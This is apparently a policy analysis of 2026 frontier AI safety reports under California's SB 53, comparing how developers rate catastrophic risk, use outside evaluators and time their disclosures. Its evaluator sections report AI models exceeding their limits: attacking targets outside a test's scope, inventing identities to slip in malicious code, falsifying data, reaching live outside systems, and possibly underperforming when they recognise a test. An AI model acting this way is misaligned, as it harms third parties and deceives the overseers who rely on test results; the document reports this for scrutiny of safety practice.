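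### Gemini 4 Argon's much longer report

With Gemini 4, Google returned to publishing a long report on the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same domains as the February card but groups weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under misuse, and AI research and misalignment under loss of control.

The arrangement and title resemble those of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, probably because both companies are following the EU code of practice. If so, European rules may be the reason for much of the extra detail that Californian readers get.

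For each misuse domain, Google first describes how someone might cause harm, then compares the model with the critical capability level, reports outside testing and draws a conclusion. For weapons and loss of control, it also assesses "tracked" capability levels, which appear beside the critical ones in Google DeepMind's April framework.

The report fills two gaps in other developers' cards. First, its chapter on weapons has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. OpenAI did not rule out that possibility in its biology rating of GPT-6 Astra, while Google at least treats it as part of the weapons assessment. Second, the report has separate sections on whether safeguards cover the dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity and on how well they withstand jailbreaks. These sections give readers something to examine in place of the single sentence about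 mitigations that the February card repeated.

Google reports that Argon does not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end, but that some components of that research are becoming automated, with humans still involved. Both can be true because speeding up one stage of a project does little for the whole if people still have to do the slowest stage. For example, if writing code takes a fifth of a project's time, the project would finish only 1.25 times as fast even if AI made that part instant. By the same reasoning, the overall pace could rise quickly once few human stages are left, so the automation of components may be the more important finding to follow in later reports.

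Google spends about 14 pages of the report on manipulation and about seven on cyberattacks, the reverse of what one would expect from SB 53's priorities. Google may have needed the extra pages to describe its experiments with human participants. The difference also suggests that Google did not write the report mainly with California's definition in mind.

### Meta's ratings before and after safeguards

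Meta covers fewer domains than Google. Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, it assesses chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. The framework's domains don't include radiological and nuclear weapons, even though SB 53 names them, or AI research, which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all assess.

The first report under this framework covered Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta first presents the catastrophic risks and the evidence behind its decision to launch, then covers ordinary content safety and the model's behaviour. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. According to PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, an automated news summary, the chemical and biological risk was high before safeguards, and Meta reported state-of-the-art refusal rates on tests with hazardous questions.

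Meta worded its conclusion as a judgement about deploying Muse Spark "within Meta AI". But systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* notes that Meta also opened a private preview of the model's API to selected partners at the same time. API users can build a model into their own software, often with fewer controls than a consumer app has. Meta's wording does not obviously cover that use.

Some of Meta's tests measured what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) reports that Meta tested Muse Spark before release with PropensityBench, a framework led by the University of Maryland. PropensityBench puts a model under simulated pressure, such as a looming deadline, and measures whether it uses a dangerous tool. A very capable model that reliably avoids harmful shortcuts may pose less risk of loss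 of control than a weaker one that takes them.

The report on Muse Spark 1.1, dated 9 July, has the clearest reasoning about release of any document in this group. Meta first rates the model's risk without safeguards as "moderate or lower" for loss of control and, it seems, "high risk" for both of the other domains. It then describes several layers of safeguards, which it says it tested, and concludes that they reduce the remaining risk in every domain to "moderate or lower". Meta gives this as its reason for releasing the model.

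When a developer rates the risk both before and after safeguards, readers can see how much the safeguards must reduce it. Neither the GPT-6 Astra card nor the Gemini 3.1 Pro card rates the risk that remains after safeguards.

Meta says its framework requires a final rating of "moderate or lower" for release, so any model it releases under the framework will presumably get that rating. The rating before safeguards and the evidence that the safeguards work are therefore more informative than the final rating. If Meta is wrong about the safeguards, a model it considers high risk without them is already in public use.

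When Meta introduced these reports, it also promised to disclose where its evaluations fell short and how it had closed the gaps. Few developers commit to this in advance, and readers can check each report for these disclosures.

### What xAI uses as evidence of catastrophic risk

xAI starts from how a model behaves. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and explains that different scenarios within these categories involve different behaviours by the model. The behaviour then stands in for the catastrophe. Nobody can safely test whether Grok would help kill thousands of people, but xAI can test whether it answers a dangerous question about a pathogen.

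xAI kept the same two categories in the card for Grok 4.20, dated 7 April 2026. It added an assessment of the model's abilities in three areas that have both good and bad uses: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. xAI carried out this part under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It names that framework in the card's introduction, so readers know which commitments to compare with the results.

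Refusal tests and knowledge tests measure different things. A 99% refusal rate on requests for help with a weapon is reassuring about ordinary use, but someone may still find a way around the refusals, and the danger then depends on what information the model can provide. A high score on a biology test measures the model's knowledge but doesn't show whether the public can access it. A developer needs both kinds of test, plus an argument that connects the results to a decision about release.

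Refusal test results also depend on the questions a developer chooses. A model can refuse a blunt request but answer the same question when a user splits it into harmless-looking steps. Testing in several languages, as xAI later did for Grok 4.6, catches one common weakness. But the refusal rate still measures performance only on xAI's own prompts, and attackers may use others.

Behaviour is probably the better evidence of loss-of-control risk, because a model that tends to deceive people is more likely to evade their control. Meta's use of PropensityBench is based on similar reasoning. Neither approach can rule out that a model behaves well because it recognises the test.

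### Modes that use more computing

Google, Meta and xAI each offer a version of a model that uses more computing power to answer each question. SB 53's threshold counts only the computing power used in training, although a model may become more dangerous when it can reason for longer or when several copies work together.

Google, xAI and Meta differ in how they report on their models' modes. Google focused its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Deep Think. xAI describes single-agent and multi-agent modes in the same Grok 4.20 card. Meta published a separate document, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a mode in which several agents explore a problem in parallel. Meta assessed this mode in the same three domains as Muse Spark and concluded that it stays at the same risk thresholds.

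Extra computing made no difference to the ratings, which is somewhat surprising. Contemplating mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning, according to systems-analysis.ru. One explanation is that a threshold covers a wide range of ability, so a model can improve a good deal without crossing the next one. Another, which Google's cyber results suggest, is that more thinking doesn't help much with some dangerous tasks.

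### Which of these models SB 53 covers

All of this assumes that the law applies to these models. Outsiders can't be sure that it does for most of them, because the cards don't show whether training took more than 10^26 operations.

Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate a model's training compute. For a typical language model, the main training run takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which is about half the threshold. Doubling both numbers would take it to almost twice the threshold. Companies usually keep both numbers secret for their closed models, so outsiders can seldom use the formula to determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Later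 reinforcement learning also counts, and developers reveal even less about that.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 probably fall under SB 53. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's leading model at the time. Google based it on Gemini 3 Pro, so if the earlier model was above the threshold, its successor is too. xAI's December 2025 framework refers to SB 53, which suggests that the company expected the law to apply to its main models.

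It is harder to tell whether Muse Spark took more than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in SB 53. At its launch, Meta said that better methods let it match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier model, with less than a tenth of the computing, as Fortune (2026) reported. That comparison doesn't show how much computing Meta used for Muse Spark, which may have been far more than it needed to match Maverick. Meta also called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company confirms that each generation works before training a larger one. That wording suggests a fairly small model by Meta's standards. If Muse Spark took fewer than 10^26 operations, Meta published the report without being required to by SB 53.

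The same question applies to the models in Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line, that Google released between February and October. Google DeepMind lists cards for four of them between May and September, from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash. If any Flash model passed the threshold, Google had to publish risk summaries for it too.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are not known to have disclosed training compute above SB 53's threshold for any model they released in 2026, so none of their release documents clearly had to include risk summaries. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so a company does not become one by selling chips or cloud access to another developer's model. It is less clear whether a company becomes one by further training another company's open-weight model. A court would have to decide whether the first company's compute counts toward the second company's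 total.

### Documents that came after the model

Several of these releases raise doubts about whether the risk document was public by the time of deployment, as SB 53 requires.

| Release | When outsiders got the model | Date of the risk document | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | Card from February, last updated on the 19th | None apparent |
| Grok 4.20 | By late February | 7 April | About six weeks |
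| Muse Spark | 8 April | Not established | Not established |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | From April, gradually | 3 June | Up to eight weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to partners | 13 October | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November, generally | No card in Google's index on 5 November | Not established |

Grok 4.20 has the longest apparent delay between release and model card among the main models. People outside xAI were already using it by late February. xAI may have regarded that version as a test release, but SB 53 has no exception for previews. xAI sometimes revises its cards and changes the date, so an earlier version of the card may have existed. Still, the gap resembles the one for Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025 and whose card was last updated on 20 August. Grok 4 came out before the law took effect, so a late card had no legal consequence then, but a late card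 for Grok 4.20 could.

Muse Spark's release date is known, but it is unclear when Meta published the model's report. When Meta announced its new reports, it wrote that they "will show" how it meets its framework's standards, so it could have published the first one on launch day or some weeks later. Meta dated the Muse Spark 1.1 report on its first page, which makes that report's timing much easier to check.

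The date for Contemplating mode comes from systems-analysis.ru, which also describes the gradual rollout. If some users had the mode in April, Meta published its assessment after they started using it. That would make Meta late only if the law required a separate report for a new mode.

Google's case depends on what its partners were doing with Gemini 4 Argon. Google presented the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published the same day, described the wider rollout as coming soon. Google's index dates the Argon card to 13 October, the day Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The matching dates suggest that Google prepared its safety documents for the wider release.

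If the partners were mainly testing Argon and reporting problems to Google, SB 53's exception for evaluation applied and no transparency report was due yet. If they were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems, the report was due on 30 September. At least some partners probably were using it this way, because Google was promoting Argon as a model for cyber defence. Google therefore probably needed to publish a report in September. It may have done so in an earlier version of the card, since the index shows only the latest update.

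Other developers have avoided this problem. OpenAI published a card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's June card covered Mythos 5 while only vetted partners could use it. A company that gives a model to partners has presumably finished the main risk tests, so it should be able to publish a summary of them at the same time.

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon on 28 October, soon after Argon, as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity. Carbon had no card on 5 November, but this doesn't by itself show that Google missed the deadline, because announcing a model isn't the same as deploying it. The report was due by 10 November at the latest, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Argon's report would be a poor substitute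 for one on Carbon, because Google presents Carbon as the stronger model.

### How the developers compare

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a good standard for documents like these. An outside reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If any step is missing, the reader has to rely on the company's judgement.

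| | Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Muse Spark 1.1 report | Grok 4.20 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, in a combined result | Not a separate domain | Yes, in a combined assessment |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Not a framework domain | Yes |
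| AI research | Yes | Not a framework domain | Not in the listed risks |
| How results appear | Numbers in three of five domains | Ratings before and after safeguards | Method and results for each risk |
| Threshold decision | Stated for every domain | Stated for every domain | Not established |
| Safeguards | Mostly left to an earlier model's documents | Several layers, tested by Meta | Not established |
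| Risk left after safeguards | Not rated | "Moderate or lower" | Not established |

Google covers the widest range of risks, but its February card doesn't show the thresholds used to draw conclusions from scores, and readers have to look for the safeguards in documents about another model. Meta covers fewer risks but connects them better to its decision. Its 1.1 report would be a good example for the others to follow if they also published the tests behind each rating.

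xAI's approach makes the first link the hardest. A refusal rate or a knowledge score is easy to measure, but a developer still has to explain how high it can go before the risk becomes unacceptable. If it leaves that out, readers can compare one Grok model with the next without learning whether either is safe enough to release.

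## What the reports say about outside evaluators

The third of SB 53's four risk summaries must cover "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Under the law, a developer can release a frontier model that nobody outside the company has tested, as long as it reports this and its own framework didn't promise outside tests.

### What the phrase requires

Officials and lawyers have paraphrased the item on outside evaluators differently. An analysis from the California Legislature describes a duty to report whether the developer used third parties, and the law firm ZwillGen also writes "whether". A summary in the National Law Review refers to the evaluators' "role", while Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, lists their "identity and role".

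"Extent" is a matter of degree, so saying only that outside evaluators were involved probably isn't enough, but the word doesn't clearly require a developer to name them. A developer could probably comply by writing that two outside organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risks before release.

The enacted law leaves out the July 2025 draft's requirements to disclose the evaluators' access, time, independence and freedom to publish. Readers would also want to know whether the evaluators tested the final model or an early version, whether the model's safeguards were on, and who paid for the work.

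If no outside evaluators tested the model, the developer should say so. The law requires a summary of the extent to which they were involved, and omitting the subject doesn't meet that requirement. If a system card doesn't mention outside evaluators, readers can't tell whether the developer used none or forgot to mention them.

SB 53 also doesn't define "third-party evaluator", and some outside help is hard to classify. To measure how well Claude Haiku 5.5 resists hidden instructions, Anthropic used a benchmark created by the security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Meta ran the University of Maryland's PropensityBench on Muse Spark. In both cases outsiders wrote the test, but the developer ran it and decided what to publish. OpenAI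 surveyed outside experts on its biology marks, but they gave advice and didn't test the model. This help is useful, but a developer that counted it as third-party evaluation would overstate how much outsiders had checked.

### Five flagship releases

The table compares one 2026 flagship release from each developer. "Not established" doesn't mean that nobody outside the company tested the model.

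| Release | Outside testers | What they tested | Access and time | Findings in the testers' own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | METR | AI research ability | Not established | Possibly a short quotation |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed firms | Alignment, monitoring, biology, cyberattacks, hidden instructions, jailbreaks | Stated for some | No, retold in the third person |
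| Gemini 4 Argon | Names not established | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Not established | Not established |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Grok 4.6 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Google structures this item well in its Argon report, covering outside testing separately for each kind of misuse so readers can see which risks outsiders examined.

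Anthropic writes in the executive summary of the June card that testing by METR was "consistent with" the company's conclusion that the model remains well below its human engineers. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes nearly the same statement. The phrase is weak, because the results of a short or easy test could be consistent with the conclusion while adding little support for it.

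A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, quotes a more specific finding from METR, that Mythos 5 is "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects that take several weeks. If the quotation is accurate, METR left open whether the model could automate shorter projects. It also answered a somewhat different question from Anthropic, which asked whether the model could replace its research staff or double the pace of progress.

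Anthropic's other cards vary in what they report about outside evaluators. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that AISI tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5 each have an introductory section called "External testing", which is about a page long at most, judging by the tables of contents.

Anthropic's web summaries of catastrophic risk for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 name no outside testers, so only the full system cards could supply that information. OpenAI reports outside tests of alignment and monitoring for Astra, but the matching parts of its appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna contain only its own tests. OpenAI doesn't explain whether outsiders skipped these two cheaper models or whether it left out the outside results.

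### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes outside evaluators in far more detail than the other documents compared here. The launch-day version already listed sections on AISI and Apollo Research in its contents.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Access and time stated | One main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks outside the assigned task, sabotage, ability to avoid monitoring | The model's raw reasoning, "limited" time | Out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
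| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with fast access and visible reasoning for two | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
| SecureBio | Biology knowledge, multi-step tasks, refusals | Versions with and without safeguards, no dates | Refused 82.9% of requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Sandboxes without public internet access, no dates | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
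| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in outside content | A version with safeguards on, no dates | Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | An interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Outside tests are worth having because they can find behavior that a developer's own tests miss, as AISI's did with Astra. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked the off-limits system. AISI built simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In about 12% of runs, Astra went after targets outside the challenge. In some cases it invented fake identities and made honest contributions to an open-source project so that developers would later accept its malicious code. When AISI's instructions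 ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in only two of 500 runs.

The outside test exposed behaviour that OpenAI's own test had missed, and OpenAI published the finding. AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems.

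Apollo's work shows how much evaluators' time and access can matter. In its simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 0.17% of its runs. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning identified the situation as a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest.

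OpenAI could probably have complied with SB 53 by writing only that Apollo had tested the model for deception. If it had added the low rate without the caveat, readers would have found the result more reassuring than Apollo did. That might also have violated the law's separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI gives the least information about the four private firms that searched for jailbreaks. It doesn't name them, so readers can't check their records or ask what they tried. Their finding also depends on OpenAI's criteria, which count a jailbreak only if it works across enough forbidden requests and leaves the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

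The whole card is in OpenAI's voice, with phrases such as "UK AISI found" and "Apollo believes". Readers can't tell whether the evaluators wrote these passages, approved them or saw them only after publication.

### Irregular's account and OpenAI's summary

Irregular also published its own account of its tests, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table shows the end of that account next to the section on Irregular in OpenAI's card.

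| | OpenAI's summary | Irregular's account |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 100%, up from 85% |
| Evasion | 52% | 52%, against 51% |
| Fully hardened targets | No successful attacks | No successful attacks |
| Irregular's overall judgement | Missing | Offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems" |
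| Level under OpenAI's framework | Critical, elsewhere in the card | Not part of the overall assessment |

The two accounts agree wherever they cover the same result. OpenAI's summary in the card gives the number of challenges Astra solved, but its biggest omission is Irregular's conclusion about what those numbers meant.

The omissions probably come from condensing a longer account, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have been trying to make Astra look safer. It rated the model Critical, and the section describes severe flaws that Astra found in real products, including one that let an outsider read and change data in a widely used cloud database. OpenAI also left out Irregular's reassuring finding that Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion.

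OpenAI in turn adds things that Irregular's assessment lacks. It reports its own laboratory trials and decides which safeguards to apply.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from 1 December, reports a result that goes well beyond the September card. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company network whose security design had passed a review. AISI did not plant a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the public versions would do worse.

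OpenAI's September card covers AISI's work on alignment and monitoring but not its test of hacking ability. AISI may have run that test after the release, so OpenAI didn't necessarily withhold anything. But anyone who reads only the card would miss some of the strongest outside evidence on the risk that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical.

### Whether evaluators tested the version that went on sale

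Developers often keep changing a model and its safeguards until shortly before release, so an evaluator may test something that the public never gets.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gives a full timeline for GPT-6.2 Astra:

- **26 October:** it received access.
- **30 October:** it sent OpenAI preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** it received updated versions.
- **13 November:** it delivered its final report, four days before the release.

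SecureBio's preliminary findings included a serious weakness in how the model handled requests to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the separate biology filters turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on the same test. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if someone got around the filters or had permission to use the model without them.

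Here an outside evaluator found a problem, the developer changed the model, and the evaluator checked the change before release. SecureBio also disclosed that it kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities. OpenAI's September card gives no such dates or terms for SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra.

The check on GPT-5.5 in April was less complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration of the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix.

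In either case, a developer could accurately write that an outside organisation had tested the safeguards before release, but only SecureBio had confirmed that the repair worked.

### Government testers, companies and research groups

SB 53 uses one phrase for organisations with very different incentives.

AISI, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, doesn't need developers as customers, but it does need them to grant access before a release. Transformer lists the US testing centre among the bodies that OpenAI and other companies allow to test unreleased models. However, OpenAI describes no US government test in its sections on GPT-6 Astra. The centre may still have tested the model, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to name each evaluator.

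Companies such as Irregular and Gray Swan are in a different position, because AI developers are natural customers for their services. A firm that hopes for work on the next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client. Readers should know about that incentive, but OpenAI doesn't state payment terms for any of Astra's evaluators, so readers can't tell which were paid contractors. Payment doesn't make a result wrong, and a security company also has a reputation to protect.

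Contractors can also add to the risk. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic blamed the incidents on test systems left connected to the internet by a bad configuration and a misunderstanding with Irregular, its evaluation partner. A full account of an evaluator's involvement would therefore cover who built and controlled the test environment as well as who scored the results.

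Research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio come closest to independent reviewers, but their independence depends on the terms they accept. SecureBio says it aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and it checks its work against that standard in its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. It added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. OpenAI doesn't say in the GPT-6 Astra card whether any of that model's evaluators accepted a similar condition.

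## Which releases need a new report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". SB 53 does not define "new" or "substantially modified", and section 22757.12 gives no official the power to define them by regulation. Paragraph (a)(6) of the text on Public.Law requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

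Whether a release is new or modified makes little practical difference, since the report must contain the same items in both cases. The harder question is which modifications require a new report. Developers often retrain a model after release to fix faults or improve its coding, and they may keep the same name. Requiring a report for every such change would give readers many nearly identical documents, but if only a new name triggered the requirement, a developer could replace a model completely without publishing a report.

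Paragraph (a)(6) gives developers a lot of room, but probably not unlimited room, to decide when a model has been substantially modified. The duty to publish in subdivision (c) doesn't depend on the developer's criterion, so a court could find that a model was substantially modified even if the framework implied otherwise. A developer that counted only models trained from scratch would be taking a real risk. If a developer set a strict criterion and then ignored it, the state could allege both a failure to publish a report and a breach of the framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic facts about a substantially modified model, but they don't have to write a framework or explain how they decide which models qualify.

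SB 53 probably doesn't require a new report when a developer changes only the filters that screen users' requests, because the law refers to a modified model and these filters usually run outside the model. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. That may have changed what users could get from the system more than a round of retraining would, even though Anthropic hadn't altered the model itself.

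### The criteria of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The three companies' published criteria differ in what sets them off and in what the company then has to do.

| Developer | Published criterion | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new model family | Publishes a card or addendum |
| OpenAI | Good reason to think the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Updates its Model Report, if the model is subject to the EU AI Act |
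| Google | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Evaluates the model |

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic promises detailed documentation "with each new model family release". Read literally, that covers Claude Fable 5 but perhaps not Fable 5.1. It is also a general promise about transparency, not the test that paragraph (a)(6) requires in the framework. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it said the framework covers risk categories, capability tiers, mitigations, model weight protection and incident response, but did not mention modified models.

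In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework vague and discretionary compared with its voluntary policy. The article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

Gallagher also quotes Google's criterion, in connection with a release in February 2026. The wording is therefore presumably from the version of the Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025 and replaced in April 2026. Google's criterion is the broadest of the three because any material improvement triggers it, whether or not the improvement makes the model more dangerous. However, it commits Google only to testing the model, so Google could keep this commitment and still break SB 53 by publishing nothing.

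### Whether OpenAI's update rules apply in California

OpenAI has the most detailed rules, but it wrote them for models within its Frontier Governance Framework "that are subject to the EU AI Act". In Section 4, OpenAI says it will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. It gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

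Most of OpenAI's main models are probably available in Europe, so this condition may exclude few of them. But a model released only in the United States, perhaps as a limited preview for American partners, would fall outside the rule.

Even for a model sold in both places, OpenAI's rules and SB 53 would often give different answers:

| Event | OpenAI's update rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much more capable | Update if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | New report |
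| The model gains a major new type of output, with no added risk | No update | New report if the change is substantial |
| New integrations make the same model riskier | Update | No new report |
| A serious incident involves the same model | Update | No new report, though the developer may have to report the incident |
| A more capable model is due in less than a month | OpenAI considers no update necessary | No exception |
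| Deadline | After a risk assessment | Before or at deployment |

The European rules are better at catching risks that appear after release, but SB 53 is stricter about changes to the model itself, because a developer must publish a report on a substantially modified version even if the new version is safer.

OpenAI reviews its Model Reports every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code of practice. The exception for an upcoming model would matter a lot in California, because OpenAI releases models so often. When the company updated GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, it published an addendum, even though it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol 19 days later.

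As worded, these rules mostly do not govern OpenAI's California reports. The main rule covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, and its test is whether the risk is still acceptable, not whether OpenAI has substantially modified the model. The framework contains no separate test for California.

OpenAI seems to give only a thin answer to paragraph (a)(6). Section 4 could be read as its account of how it decides when a new report is needed, since OpenAI equates its Model Reports with SB 53's transparency reports and doesn't limit the whole section to Europe. It says there that it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to determine whether the Model Report needs an update. But OpenAI says only that it may run these tests "from time to time", and it doesn't say what result would make a new report necessary. One sentence defining a substantial modification for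 SB 53 would be a better answer.

### Addenda, full cards and updates under the same name

Developers have documented more changes than these criteria require. The list on OpenAI's Deployment safety page, for example, includes many kinds of documents.

| Changed or related model | Document |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, October | Joint update |
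| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October | Addendum to the Luna card |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Its own system card |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | New system card |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | New model card that relies on the Gemini 3 Pro card |

The October updates to Sol and Luna are especially useful because the models kept their names. Without a document, a customer who had read the September results would have had little reason to suspect that those results might no longer apply.

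SB 53 doesn't mention addenda, but an addendum can probably satisfy the law if it and the card it updates together contain all eleven items and are true of the new version. The older card can supply the company's contact details and, if nothing has changed, the supported languages. The addendum has to supply the new release date and the results of any assessments the developer ran on the changed model. Readers also need to know which of the old results the developer thinks still apply.

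An add-on to a system card can contain a lot of new risk content. In the GPT-6 Astra card's appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI gave each model its own ratings, one level below Astra's in cybersecurity, and reported separate test results for biology, hacking, alignment and monitoring.

These results show why a reference to the main card would not have been enough. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so readers who applied that rating to Luna would have greatly overestimated the smaller model. If a changed model is stronger than its predecessor, readers who relied on the predecessor's rating would underestimate it, which would be more dangerous.

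Anthropic mostly avoids the question of which releases need a new report by publishing new cards even for minor versions. It published one for Fable 5.1 three months after Fable 5, although it drew the same conclusions about weapons and automated research, and another for Fable 5.2 in November. The drawback is that readers who want to know what changed have to compare two very long documents.

A document's name is a poor guide to how complete it is. Google called its Gemini 3.1 Pro document a model card, but it relied so heavily on the Gemini 3 Pro card that it worked much like an addendum.

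Small updates can add up to a substantial change. If a developer updates a model five times and each update raises its score on a dangerous task by three points, each update may look minor next to the version before it, but the model now scores 15 points higher than the one in the published card. SB 53 doesn't specify which version a developer must use for comparison. OpenAI's six-month review handles this well by comparing the model's capabilities with those at the time of the last report update. A California criterion should use the same baseline.

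### Corrections to published cards

Developers also revise cards when the model hasn't changed. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record from a service that monitors companies' policies, compares versions of the card from 8 and 14 July. The service counted 251 modified sentences, but nearly all the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page layout.

The one notable addition was a changelog. It records that on 10 July Anthropic updated a section on BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds information on the web, and added instructions for reproducing the result through its public API. ConductAtlas saw no apparent change to the risk findings.

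Other corrections have mattered more. For example, Anthropic changed the alignment rating in its June system card, and xAI changed the cybersecurity results for Grok 4.6.

SB 53 doesn't require a new report when a developer corrects an existing one, because the developer hasn't deployed anything new. It doesn't expressly require corrections either, but its ban on materially false statements gives developers a reason to make them. A company that discovers a serious error about catastrophic risk and leaves it online would have trouble arguing that it acted in good faith. Section 22757.12 doesn't require a changelog or an archive of earlier versions, so if a developer replaces the file without keeping the old one, readers lose the version published at release.

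### Gemini 3 Deep Think

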